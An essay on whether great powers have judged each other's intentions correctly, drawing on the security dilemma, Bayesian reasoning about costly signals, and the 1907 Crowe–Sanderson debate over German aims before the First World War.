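# Have great powers judged each other's intentions correctly? The historical evidence and what it implies for American and Chinese AI aims

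## What it means to judge a rival's intentions correctly

A government that faces a powerful rival has to estimate both what the rival could do with its armies, missiles, factories and allies, and what the rival's leaders plan to do. Strength alone does not determine how much a rival frightens its neighbours. French nuclear weapons could destroy British cities, but no recent British government has built its defence policy around that danger, because British leaders believe France does not plan to attack.

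Leaders' beliefs about a rival's intentions strongly affect how their states treat it. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo observes in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) that states are more likely to build up their forces or strike first when their leaders believe an adversary poses a tangible threat. Sebastian Rosato argues in a 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, that governments confident of a rival's peaceful plans can stay on good terms with it as its power rises and falls, while those that are unsure treat any unfavourable shift in military power as a threat.

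Scholars who have studied twentieth-century diplomatic archives disagree about how often governments judged their rivals' intentions correctly, and about whether they could have known those intentions. The dispute matters today because the United States and China distrust each other's long-term intentions, and each now also wonders what the other wants from artificial intelligence. Before anyone can count successes and failures, they need to define success, which is less simple than it looks.

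### Intentions, motives and capabilities

A state's capabilities are what it has the means to do, and its intentions are what it plans to do, especially about using force or changing the existing order. "State" here means the fairly small number of people who decide its policy. Rosato defines intentions narrowly, as plans about the threat or use of force over the medium to long term. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses a slightly wider definition, foreign policy plans with regard to the status quo.

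A motive is the reason behind the plan, such as safety, wealth, status or ideology. One motive can produce opposite intentions. A government that wants only security may plan to get it peacefully or, as Rosato points out, by eliminating its rivals. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives a less drastic example. A country that depends on imports may seize land abroad to keep supplies flowing in wartime, although its leaders would not have sought territory if anyone could have guaranteed them access. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) uses the word "greedy" for states that want to expand for reasons other than security, because the usual words, "aggressive" and "expansionist", do not distinguish them from states that expand for security. So evidence that a government was frightened does not establish that its intentions were peaceful.

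Yarhi-Milo places intentions on a three-step scale. A status quo power wants only to keep its relative position. An opportunistic power would like a change in its favour and may have plans ready in case a chance arises, but it does not seek one out and holds back when it expects to lose a lot by acting. An expansionist power is strongly determined to extend its power and influence beyond its borders.

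The scale is rough. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, concedes that almost every state will sometimes try to improve its position if the sacrifice and risk are minimal, so a strict reading would make nearly every state an opportunist. He therefore defines an aggressive state as one whose leaders will make strenuous and dangerous efforts to change things. Judging this depends on the sacrifices and risks those leaders expected. Many Western leaders took the North Korean attack of 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand, but it now seems clear to Jervis that Stalin approved it only because he was convinced the Americans would not resist. Stalin's place on the scale therefore depends on which reading of the invasion is right.

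### The security dilemma

Two governments that both belong at the status quo end may still fail to get along because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Jervis contrasts this with private life, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. A navy large enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid its neighbours' coasts, and no higher authority can enforce a promise not to. The neighbours therefore build ships of their own, and the first government, which knows its own plans are defensive, sees the new ships as a sign of hostility. A series of such steps, each taken for defence and each read by the other side as proof of bad intent, is called a spiral.

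Jervis explains the logic with Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they can trap the stag and all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. A hunter who says he doubts the others therefore gives them a reason to doubt him.

A made-up example shows how a government's choice to arm depends on its beliefs about its rival. Suppose restraint on both sides is worth 4 to the government, arming while the rival holds back 3, arming on both sides 2, and being the only one unarmed 1. If the government gives a probability *p* to its rival's restraint, it can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from arming, so holding back is better once *p* passes one half. If being the only one unarmed would be a disaster,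 worth −7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.9, although nothing about the rival has changed. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, and the example shows that this is because leaders of a vulnerable state have to be much surer of their rival before they can risk trusting it. But *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, and even a perfectly peaceful rival may arm because its own leaders are afraid.

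### False alarms and missed threats

A government can overestimate how aggressive a rival is, which is a false alarm, or underestimate it, which is a missed threat. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described how each mistake can lead to war. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* is a short summary for students.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes its rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival, frightened or angry, behaves worse. The government concludes that the punishment was too mild and increases it, and two states with only minor differences can end up at war. A government that wrongly sees a rival as hostile can therefore turn it into an enemy. Leaders find it hard to see their own part in this. They believe circumstances forced them to be tough and assume the other side knows it, so they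 mistake its anger for unprovoked malice.

The deterrence model describes the opposite error. A government makes concessions because it believes they will satisfy its rival. The rival's leaders conclude that they frightened it into conceding, and they demand more. When the government finally decides to stand firm, the rival's leaders do not believe its warnings, go a step too far and set off the war that everyone was trying to avoid. The government misjudged its rival's aims, and the rival then misjudged the government's resolve. A government that misses a threat therefore loses both what it conceded and the credibility of its final warning.

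What makes the choice so uncomfortable is that the cure for one mistake is often the cause of the other. Firmness holds an expansionist rival back and provokes a frightened one, and conciliation does the reverse. Often, then, no policy is safe whatever the rival wants. (In some cases either policy would work, and in others neither would.)

Judging a rival's aims correctly does not always settle which policy to adopt. The course summary makes an exception for aggressors who do not know they are aggressors and who forget each act of expansion as soon as it is over. Conciliation may be safer with such leaders because they will experience firmness as an injustice. Jervis makes the opposite exception for states that have purely defensive motives but are so insecure that no reasonable assurance would calm them. Trying to conciliate such a state is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

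### How sure can a government be?

Rosato calls his own answer "intentions pessimism" and sets it out in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). He argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers have benign intentions, because the information that would justify such confidence is extraordinarily hard to get. Only a handful of people know the plans that matter, and they have reasons to disguise those plans whether they are peaceful or not. They can also change their minds, or lose office to someone with other ideas. The argument does not depend on most great powers being aggressive. A pessimist can accept that a given rival was peaceful all along, but denies that anyone on the other side could have been sure of it, and governments that are not sure will arm and look for allies.

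Reassurance theorists think a peaceful government can do something about this by sending a costly signal, an act that an aggressive state would be less willing to take. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other, provided that they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. The signal has to be risky enough to deter a deceiver, but not so risky that an honest government won't send it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Yarhi-Milo lists the kinds of acts scholars have in mind: joining an international institution with binding rules, pulling out of an intervention in a weaker country, and signing an arms control agreement with effective verification. The theory requires only that rivals can reassure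 each other, even if they usually don't. Kydd and three other scholars replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015).

### What one signal can do

A small calculation shows what the two views disagree about. Suppose that a rival has troops in a third country, and observers agree that a peaceful rival would withdraw them with probability 0.6 and an aggressive one with probability 0.2. If the troops leave, what should the observers conclude about the rival's intentions?

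One observer began by putting the chance that the rival was peaceful at 50%. For this observer, the chance that the rival was peaceful and would withdraw was 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, and the chance that it was aggressive and would withdraw was 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. Since the rival did withdraw, only these two possibilities remain. "Peaceful" accounts for 0.30 of their combined 0.40, so the observer moves to 75%. A more suspicious colleague began at 10%. Her two figures are 0.06 and 0.18, so she moves to 25%.

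| Belief at the start that the rival is peaceful | After a withdrawal | If no withdrawal comes | After a promise that both types would make equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 5% | 10% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. A withdrawal is three times as likely from a peaceful rival as from an aggressive one, so both observers should triple their odds that the rival is peaceful. His rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and hers from 1:9 to 1:3. They still disagree, though neither has reasoned badly. She would need to see two more withdrawals, each as telling as the first, to reach the 75% that he reached after one. The promise changes neither estimate, because a rival of either type would have made it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

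The observers might also disagree about the 0.2. Yarhi-Milo expects people who already hold hawkish views to explain a reassuring act away as a trick or a response to money troubles at home. If the suspicious observer thinks an aggressive but impoverished rival would withdraw with probability 0.5, the same withdrawal raises her estimate from 10% to just under 12%. An outsider who sees her estimate barely change cannot easily tell whether she is being stubborn or has a defensible view of the rival's finances. Yarhi-Milo also argues that some decision-makers will not revise their beliefs at all, even when the information is valuable and the rival gave something up to convey it, while a vivid impression from a personal meeting sways them a good deal, though the other leader may have given up nothing to make it.

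Glaser objects to assuming the worst whenever a rival's forces could serve either attack or defence. If the evidence does not help an observer tell which the rival intends, the observer's assessment should stay the same rather than become more fearful.

An observer who is 75% sure that a rival is peaceful still has to decide whether to arm. In the arming example, even if every peaceful rival would hold back and no aggressive one would, 75% is enough to justify restraint when the threshold is 50%, but far too low when it is 90%. Pessimists and their critics disagree partly about how much governments can learn about a rival's intentions, and partly about how much they need to learn, which depends on how much a mistake would hurt them.

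### Three tests of a judgment

"They judged the rival correctly" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the judgment was right about the rival's aims at the time, that the people who made it were as confident as their evidence allowed and no more, or that it remained true of the rival's later aims.

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) distinguishes between whether a perception turned out to be accurate and whether it was reasonable given the information people had at the time. Good analysis can produce a wrong answer, and people are often right for the wrong reasons. Jervis's example is Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office, whose picture of Hitler was quite accurate, though Jervis doubts that he reasoned better or had more evidence than the colleagues who disagreed with him.

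Judgments stated as probabilities are even harder to assess. Suppose an adviser says there is a 90 percent chance that a rival is aggressive, and historians later learn from the archives that it was not. The adviser's confidence may still have been warranted, because judgments made with 90 percent confidence should be wrong about one time in ten. Checking this would require many judgments by the same adviser in comparable situations, which are rare in international politics.

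Later aims need their own test because, as Jervis put it in 1978, decision-makers committed to the status quo "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". A government may correctly judge that its rival is content in one decade, then face a rival with new leaders and new opportunities in the next. A policy of permanent disarmament based on that first judgment could still be a disaster. Even aims that stay constant may offer little comfort. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a current dispute over China's goals, one objection is that Beijing's tolerance for risk has grown along with its capabilities even if its goals have not changed.

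The three tests also require different evidence. To establish the rival's aims at the time, a historian needs the rival's own records. To establish whether the observer's confidence was warranted, the historian needs the observer's files, which show what information the observer had at the time. Judgments about the rival's later aims can be checked only against later history, which contemporaries did not have.

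### Why grading is hard

Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study which signs British leaders relied on to judge Nazi Germany's intentions, and which signs American leaders relied on to judge the Soviet Union's. She declined to say whether the leaders judged correctly, explaining that she would first have had to establish what the German and Soviet leaders "genuinely believed their own intentions to be at the time".

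Her caution is reasonable. She chose Western democracies as her observers mainly because the material from non-democracies does not show well enough what their leaders and analysts thought when they assessed an adversary. Even with every relevant record open, Jervis thinks, a state's intentions may be impossible to determine afterwards. Rosato notes that scholars who have both the documents and hindsight still debate whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony.

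A leader may also have had no settled intention to judge. Jervis remarks that a statesman may start without well-defined perceptions and develop them later to fit what he has already done, and the same could be true of his plans. Opportunistic leaders are the hardest to judge because they intend to take something only if it becomes easy, and if it never does, they may not know themselves what they would have done. Whether an aim looks offensive or defensive can also depend on how far back its motives are traced. On one account, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to gain leverage over West Berlin, which looks offensive, but Jervis finds largely defensive reasons why he cared so much about West Berlin.

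Once a war has broken out, the documents that pointed towards it look like clear warnings, and the ones that pointed elsewhere look like noise. Leaders who have been badly surprised usually conclude that they misread the other side's motives, when they may have understood its motives and misread its situation. Scholars also study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so the famous failures are a poor basis for estimating how often countries misjudge each other. Jervis says that, because of this imbalance, little is known about whether countries that get along do so because they see each other accurately. He suspects that routine and constraint matter more.

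The most awkward difficulty is that a government's judgment of a rival can change the rival. If a government mistakes a contented rival for an expansionist one, and arms and recruits allies in response, it may frighten the rival into doing what the government feared. Anyone who then compares the prediction with the outcome will count the mistaken judgment as correct. The opposite happens when a government sees a real threat in time, arms, and deters it. Because no attack comes, historians treat its accurate warning as hysteria. Judging either government fairly requires knowing what the rival wanted before it began reacting to how it was treated, and in a long rivalry such a moment may be hard to find.

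## Britain and Germany before 1914, and the Crowe–Sanderson dispute

In early 1907 two British officials wrote opposing interpretations of the same German conduct. Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk in the Foreign Office, had grown up in Germany and had a German mother and a German wife. He thought German governments had spent twenty years bullying Britain into concessions. Thomas Sanderson, who had retired the year before as the office's highest civil servant, thought the Germans had mostly behaved like touchy newcomers who drove hard bargains. Both men knew the files and disagreed mainly about what the events meant, so their exchange shows that the same evidence could support different judgments of a rival's intentions.

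In April 1904 Britain and France settled their old colonial disputes in an agreement, the entente, under which Britain promised France diplomatic support in Morocco. A year later the German government challenged the French position there. It threatened war and demanded an international conference, and the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, lost his post. When the conference met at Algeciras in 1906, Britain stood by France, and the Germans gave way. The crisis made it urgent to determine whether Britain and Germany had stumbled into a passing quarrel or had permanently conflicting interests.

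### Crowe's case

Crowe (1907), in *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, argued that Britain, an island with a scattered empire and imported food, could survive only by commanding the sea. He accepted that because a supreme navy could reach any country with a coast, other countries would naturally fear Britain and might combine to overthrow it. He argued that Britain had avoided this by aligning its policy with what most nations wanted above all, which was to stay independent. Under its balance-of-power policy, Britain had always opposed whichever state was strong enough to dictate to the rest. Crowe wrote that if Germany sought such dominance, British opposition would take "almost the form of a law of nature".

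Crowe recognized the security dilemma here but treated Britain as an exception. He thought other nations minded British sea power less than they would mind anyone else's, partly because Britain kept its markets open to them. Open markets may have reassured a Dutch merchant, but they did little to reassure a German minister who wondered what would happen to his country's trade in a war with Britain.

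Crowe looked to Prussian history to judge whether Germany wanted to dominate Europe. Prussia's kings had set out to turn a small state into a large one, and he thought the German Empire of 1871 had inherited their ambition and now wanted to be a "World Power" with colonies and a fleet. He quoted the Kaiser's remarks about tridents and maritime dominion, but warned that it was easy to exaggerate the importance of any one of them. All this is rather weak evidence of intentions. Crowe himself noted that other countries had made larger and bloodier conquests, and a historian of the British Empire could have written a similar account.

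Crowe's main evidence was a list of quarrels since 1884, when Bismarck, the German chancellor, began seeking colonies. It included disputes over South-West Africa, the Cameroons, New Guinea, Zanzibar, Samoa, the Transvaal and the Chinese coast. He found the same pattern each time. The German government began with an openly hostile act, and British ministers, though indignant, gave it what it wanted in the hope of restoring the friendship. Relations were then friendly until the next demand. By 1907 Germany had received almost everything it was known to have asked for. When officials asked the German ambassador what else would improve relations, he could offer only generalities.

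Crowe thought Bismarck had bullied Britain for a purpose. Bismarck feared a coalition of France and Russia, and he tried to make life so unpleasant for Britain that it would join his Triple Alliance with Austria-Hungary and Italy. His successors, in Crowe's view, kept up the bullying but forgot its purpose. Crowe compared their conduct since 1890 to that of "a professional blackmailer", who comes back for more after every payment and whose trade usually collapses at the first firm refusal. The comparison fits the deterrence model, in which each concession teaches the rival to ask again. Readers have tended to overlook that it suits an opportunistic state better than an expansionist one, since a blackmailer wants a steady income and has no interest in ruining his victim.

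Crowe cited France as proof that firmness worked. French governments had also extracted concessions from Britain until 1898, when Britain refused to give way over a French expedition to Fashoda on the upper Nile. France was resentful for a while, then behaved better, and signed the entente six years later. But the parallel with Germany covered only the rebuff, not the settlement that followed. Britain and France could trade concessions in real disputes, notably over Egypt and Morocco, whereas Crowe insisted that Britain and Germany had no such disputes and so could not reach the same kind of understanding.

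### Two hypotheses and one policy

Crowe then set out two theories that could each explain the record. The first was that German leaders were deliberately seeking political hegemony and command of the sea, which would threaten their neighbours' independence and eventually Britain's existence. The second was that they had no such plan. They were promoting trade, culture and influence wherever they peacefully could, and leaving it to the future whether great changes in the world might some day give Germany a larger share of it. On the three-step scale, the first theory describes an expansionist power and the second comes close to describing an opportunistic one.

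Crowe saw a serious objection to the first theory, that Germany was planning to destroy British power. A government with that plan would want to keep the British friendly and unsuspecting until it was ready to act, and German governments had done the opposite. They also seemed to be toying with several ambitious schemes at once, in South America, Asia Minor and the North Sea, each of which was bound to make a different enemy. This looked to Crowe like the work of confused statesmen "not fully realizing" where their policies were leading.

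But Crowe did not choose between the two explanations. He wrote that it was not easy to do so with anything near certainty, and that a British government did not need to, because the same conduct was right in either case. He reasoned that unplanned growth might turn into a conscious design at any stage, and that if Germany became dominant without having planned to, its position would be just as dangerous to everyone else.

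The policy Crowe recommended was milder than his memorandum's reputation suggests. He did not want a weak Germany, because France and Russia might then dominate Europe. He would not oppose German trade, coaling stations or industrial concessions. He also opposed telling Germany how many ships to build, because he expected that to make the Germans more determined, but he wanted Britain to build two ships for every German one. He thought Britain should announce this policy openly, resist at once if anyone infringed its interests or its allies', and stop making one-sided concessions.

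The argument that Britain need not know which theory is true, because one policy is best under both, fails if the policy can affect which theory *becomes* true. Crowe had just said that the second could turn into the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that German leaders with a settled plan will certainly make their bid if Britain is accommodating, and will make it half the time if Britain is firm. Leaders without a plan will drift into a bid 10% of the time if Britain is accommodating, and 30% of the time if British firmness alarms them. A minister who thinks a settled plan 50% likely should be firm, because firmness lowers the overall chance of a bid from 55% to 40%. A minister who thinks it 20% likely should be accommodating, because firmness raises the chance from 28% to 34%. Firmness is the better policy only if a plan is more than about 29% likely, so ministers do have to judge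 how likely a plan is.

Crowe could reply that firmness would make drifting leaders more careful, as his blackmailer comparison implies. If that is true, his conclusion stands, but it depends on a claim about how Germans react to pressure, and neither hypothesis includes such a claim or mentions fear. Crowe recorded that the alliance between France and Russia had filled Germany with "concern and anxiety", and that the entente had alarmed the Kaiser's government. He treated the alarm as annoyance at an obstacle to German supremacy, and did not consider whether fear might lead to the same behaviour.

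Crowe's conditional policy also left the hardest judgment to others. Britain was to tolerate "legitimate" expansion and oppose anything that hurt British interests, but Crowe offered no test for telling the two apart, as Eric Fleury and Holly James point out in an essay for Classics of Strategy. A minister who believed Crowe's first theory, that Germany sought hegemony, would see a threat in a coaling station that another minister would ignore.

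### Sanderson's reply

Sanderson received a copy of the memorandum and answered it on 21 February in 28 numbered paragraphs, often relying on memory. Gooch and Temperley (1928) printed the reply with Crowe's marginal answers in *British Documents on the Origins of the War 1898-1914*.

Crowe had accused the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, of bad faith for telling the German parliament in 1904 that Germany had nothing to fear from the entente, then using Morocco to attack the entente a year later. Sanderson read the 1904 speech as an invitation to discuss German interests. He noted that Britain had done so over the Egyptian debt, and that the Germans "were not in the end unreasonable". In his view, they set out to humiliate France because Delcassé, the French foreign minister, had ignored them and worked to isolate them, though he agreed that they had also wanted to separate Britain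 from France. Crowe answered that Britain had needed German consent in Egypt because Germany had treaty rights there, whereas France was threatening no such rights in Morocco, where Germany had repeatedly claimed only economic interests.

They also differed over the beginning of German colonial policy. Crowe held that Bismarck had deceived the British ambassador, Lord Ampthill, about his plans until the last moment. Sanderson remembered that Bismarck disliked colonies because they would weaken Germany against France, and that he even encouraged British annexations in West Africa in the hope that the German demand for colonies would die down. By his account, when the demand grew too strong, Bismarck explained his difficulty to Ampthill and asked for help. Britain could give only some, and Bismarck blamed Britain to protect himself at home. Crowe replied that "deception" was the right word,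 and that Bismarck had later published a despatch explaining his policy to the British that nobody had ever delivered to them. Lord Fitzmaurice, a junior minister who read both papers, joked that Crowe wanted Bismarck prosecuted while Sanderson thought him only civilly liable.

The Transvaal is the clearest case in which both men could cite the same facts to support their views. Germany had courted this Boer republic in southern Africa, although Britain controlled its foreign relations by treaty. Sanderson explained that the German government was disappointed with its own African colonies and hoped that the Transvaal's friendship would help it acquire Portugal's. Britain therefore signed a secret agreement with Germany on which Portuguese colonies each country might claim if Portugal needed a loan. Germany at once lost interest in the Boers. Crowe wrote beside this passage that Sanderson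 had confirmed "my theory of political blackmail", but he did not respond to what happened next. Portugal raised the money elsewhere, with open British approval, and pledged no colonies to anyone. The Germans had kept their side of the bargain and received nothing, and Sanderson thought this had left considerable resentment in Berlin.

| Incident | Crowe's memorandum | Sanderson's reply | Crowe's answer |
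|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa, 1880s | German agents established dubious claims to much of the Sultan of Zanzibar's land | Britain and France had promised to respect Zanzibar; Germany had not. Britain got its full share of Africa | He objected only to the method: a friendly request would have gained as much |
| Congo railway strip, 1894 | Germany objected in a menacing tone and never explained what harm the strip would do | The strip would have put Britain on a third side of German East Africa | He suspected an unrecorded British promise. Grey recalled the German argument: Britain had sought the strip in earlier talks and dropped it when Germany objected |
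| German mail ships, Boer War | Germany threatened hostility until Britain gave up searching neutral ships | Britain seized three liners, searched two from top to bottom and found nothing | Britain yielded as a friendly gesture, and Germany used it for further agitation |
| Yangtsze agreement, 1900 | Britain tied its own hands in China for nothing | German conduct was "shifty", but the agreement did Britain no harm | Britain made a gratuitous concession and "got less than nothing in return" |

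Crowe sometimes had the better evidence. Sanderson knew of no basis for the claim that Germany had repeatedly invited Britain to join the Triple Alliance. Crowe cited a German ambassador who had spoken in 1895 of eight years of "strenuous efforts" to bring Britain in, and added that papers from 1901 included a draft treaty in Sanderson's own handwriting. But Germany's long pursuit of an alliance also suggests that its leaders were probably not plotting Britain's ruin.

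Elsewhere Crowe trusted evidence that suited him. Sanderson saw no reason to doubt that Germany had declined a Russian invitation to put joint pressure on Britain during the Boer War, but Crowe was sure that Germany had sounded out France and Russia about attacking Britain. He relied on information from Delcassé, whom German pressure had driven from office in 1905, though a diplomatic report from Madrid also supported the claim. Lord Salisbury, then prime minister, had told Queen Victoria in 1900 that he doubted whether France and Russia had ever proposed joint action against Britain to Germany.

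### How the British Empire looked from outside

After discussing the incidents, Sanderson wrote that Germany had been a great power for only 35 years, after half a century of helpless longing for unity. He thought such a nation was bound to be arrogant, over-eager and quick to feel slighted, and that its leaders lived in constant insecurity between two powerful and discontented neighbours. This explanation supplied the motive that Crowe had left out. Sanderson criticised German diplomats for negotiating by showing how disagreeable they could be if they did not get their way, but he denied that German policy was an "unchequered record of black deeds".

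Sanderson then turned to Britain's own conduct, arguing that if acquiring territory was immoral, Germany's sins since 1871 were light beside Britain's. He thought a country that treats every change as a chance to gain is not much worse than one that treats every change as a threat and demands compensation. The empire, he said, must look to a foreigner reading British newspapers like "some huge giant sprawling over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", screaming whenever anyone came near. He recalled a South African delegate who told Lord Salisbury that the Germans were said to be good neighbours, but that his people would prefer to have no neighbours at all.

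Crowe wrote nothing beside Sanderson's comparison of the British Empire to a giant, but he did answer the passages around it. When Sanderson said that Britain had sometimes defended its interests in ways that obstructed German ambitions, Crowe wrote, "But surely this is not an offence, but a duty." He complained, with some justice, that Sanderson mentioned many occasions of comfortable cooperation without naming them. Sanderson also expected German public opinion to become a moderating force, but Crowe saw no sign of this and thought it imprudent to plan on it.

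Sanderson and Crowe favored surprisingly similar policies. Sanderson advised consulting the Germans early, making no important concession without getting something in return, and leaving them room to expand where this would not harm British interests. Crowe noted that he had said practically the same. They disagreed mainly about how Germany would behave. Sanderson thought it would be unreasonable for Germany to want a quarrel with Britain, although it might want a better chance of success if one came. Crowe was unwilling to rely on Germany being reasonable.

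Crowe was hard to reassure for another reason as well. Sir Frank Lascelles, the ambassador in Berlin, observed in his annual report that the Kaiser had not broken the peace in nineteen years on the throne, though he could have found or made an occasion for war. Crowe objected in the margin that the Kaiser had not had one "with the reasonable certainty of winning". This is a fair point, since an opportunist would also have kept the peace in those years. But it means that Crowe could infer almost nothing about German intentions from nineteen years of peace, and it is not obvious what German behaviour would have given him better evidence.

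### Who read them, and with what effect

Crowe's memorandum got a much warmer reception than Sanderson's reply. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, called the memorandum "most valuable" and sent it to the prime minister and four other ministers. Charles Hardinge, Sanderson's successor, was surprised that Sanderson had "taken up the cudgels for Germany" and decided to do nothing further with the reply. Grey wrote that it could "all come to rest now". According to Gooch and Temperley, the reply was not printed for confidential circulation until September 1908. Fitzmaurice praised Crowe's memorandum but thought it might have underrated the Kaiser, whom he compared to "a cat in a cupboard" that might jump out anywhere.

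Corp (1976), in *The Transformation of the Foreign Office 1900-1907*, gives reasons to doubt that the memorandum changed British policy. Suspicion of Germany had been growing in the Foreign Office for years, and Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 and the Moroccan crisis had brought it to a peak. The officials who held that view already occupied most of the important posts, and Corp thinks the memorandum ended an argument they had nearly won. Even Lascelles, the leading friend of Germany in the diplomatic service, wrote that he entirely agreed with its conclusion, though he thought there was something to be said for the other side on one or two points. Corp reads his assent and Sanderson's as a sign that the two camps no longer differed in practice.

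Officials may have agreed with Crowe's memorandum so readily because he had not asked them to agree about German aims. Fleury and James, in Classics of Strategy, read it as an attempt to build a consensus among officials with different views. Crowe refused to choose between the hypotheses, so officials could endorse the memorandum whether they thought Germany was following a master plan or had no coherent policy. As a result, the office stopped discussing which hypothesis was right. Grey went on negotiating with Germany for years, so the memorandum had probably not settled the question for him.

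### The fleet as evidence

Crowe contradicted himself about the German navy. He wrote that a plan for hegemony was perhaps the only quite consistent explanation of Germany's persistence in building it. Three pages later he wrote that, whether or not Germany had such a plan, it would be wise to build as powerful a navy as it could afford. If the second statement is right, the size of the fleet could not show whether Germany sought hegemony, because its leaders would have built it either way.

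The German fleet's design was more revealing, and German records contain evidence about it that Crowe could not have known. Alfred von Tirpitz, who took over the navy office in 1897, told the Kaiser that summer that Britain was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. He wanted battleships that could fight between Heligoland and the Thames, rather than cruisers to protect distant trade. The navy law of 1900 doubled the planned battle fleet. Its official justification became known as the "risk theory". The theory was that the German fleet did not have to equal the British one if, even in defeat, it could do enough damage to leave Britain exposed to other naval powers. Britain would then avoid a war and treat German wishes with more respect.

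The fleet was therefore aimed at Britain from the start, as Crowe suspected. But the risk theory describes a plan to gain leverage, which is closer to Sanderson's remark about facing a quarrel with better chances than to a plan to destroy the British Empire. Historians disagree about whether Tirpitz would have stopped there. Paul Kennedy thinks he hoped eventually to have a fleet that could beat the British. The theory suited either aim, and Tirpitz had good reason not to say which he preferred.

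Tirpitz's plans also weaken Crowe's best argument against a German design, which was that real plotters would have kept Britain in good humour. Tirpitz expected a "danger zone", several years when Britain might destroy the unfinished fleet, and German diplomacy was supposed to avoid trouble until it had passed. German leaders knew they should avoid antagonising Britain, as Crowe thought any plotter would, but they antagonised it over Morocco anyway. Their clumsiness therefore doesn't settle whether they had a plan.

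In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a way to end the naval race. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war. The British would promise only not to attack Germany without provocation or join others in doing so, and Tirpitz and the Kaiser would not give up their new navy bill. The talks failed. Bethmann Hollweg's request for neutrality would make sense if German leaders planned to conquer France, but also if they feared a war against France and Russia together.

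That December Haldane warned the German ambassador that Britain would not let Germany crush France. The Kaiser took this as proof of British enmity, though Haldane had only restated Crowe's starting principle. On 8 December the Kaiser met his military chiefs without his chancellor. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, said that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half. Fritz Fischer and John Röhl, two historians who stress German responsibility for 1914, treat this "war council" as important evidence that German leaders were choosing their moment for war. Sceptics reply that no coherent programme of preparation followed, and that an admiral who attended wrote in his diary that the result amounted to almost nothing. The meeting shows that the head of the army wanted war, but not that the government had decided on one.

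### What German leaders believed about Britain

German leaders also misjudged Britain at least twice. The first mistake, which Crowe described, came in 1905, when Friedrich von Holstein, the senior adviser in the German foreign office, persuaded Bülow that a frightened British government would never stand by France, Britain's opponent for centuries. German delegates at Algeciras were still urging Britain to change sides in 1906. Crowe observed that the entente had begun as a settlement of particular disputes, and that the German effort to break it had turned it into common resistance. The second mistake was a similar belief behind the risk theory, that Britain would stay on bad terms with France and Russia, when in fact it had settled its differences with both by 1907.

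In July 1914 Bethmann backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia at the risk of a European war, and hoped that Britain would stay out. On the evening of 29 July he told the British ambassador that if Britain stayed neutral, Germany would take no French territory in Europe, but he would not promise the same for French colonies. That night he learned that Grey had warned the German ambassador not to count on Britain staying out if France became involved, and he began to urge Vienna to accept more limited action. It was too late to stop the war, and Britain joined after German troops entered Belgium.

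Haldane's warning of 1912 and repeated reports from the German ambassador in London gave Bethmann reason to doubt that Britain would stay neutral. But the British cabinet had not decided what to do, and several ministers opposed fighting. London was also preoccupied with Ireland. In her 2015 review essay *Guilt or Responsibility?*, the historian Annika Mombauer quotes the prime minister's wife, who noted that on 30 July everyone was still talking about civil war there. Bethmann could not have discovered an intention that Britain had not yet formed, but he was wrong to stake so much on its neutrality. He misjudged British resolve rather than British aims, because Britain did prefer not to fight until it expected to see France defeated.

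### What divides the historians

Fischer revived the argument over German aims in the 1960s when he claimed that German leaders had started a premeditated war. By the 1980s, according to Mombauer, most historians had reached a compromise: few accepted that Germany had planned a war for aggressive aims, but most agreed that it bore a larger share of responsibility than the other great powers. Scholars have since spent more time on those other governments. Sean McMeekin argued in 2011 that Russia went to war to seize Constantinople and the Straits, but he has not convinced most of his colleagues. Stefan Schmidt found that French leaders did not set out to turn the crisis into a war but were ready to risk one to strengthen their alliance with Russia.

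Historians of British policy divide along a similar line. Kennedy thinks Germany's industrial growth, and the fleet it paid for, gave Britain good reason for alarm. Niall Ferguson thinks British officials exaggerated the threat from a country that had lost the naval race and whose aims would have stayed limited if Britain had kept out. Christopher Clark, whose *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across Europe, also doubts that German behaviour alone explains British hostility. Andreas Rose, in *Between Empire and Continent* (2017), argues that worries about Russia and the empire did much to shape British policy, and that journalists and officials inflated the German danger. Thomas Otte, however, finds recklessness in every capital except London in July 1914.

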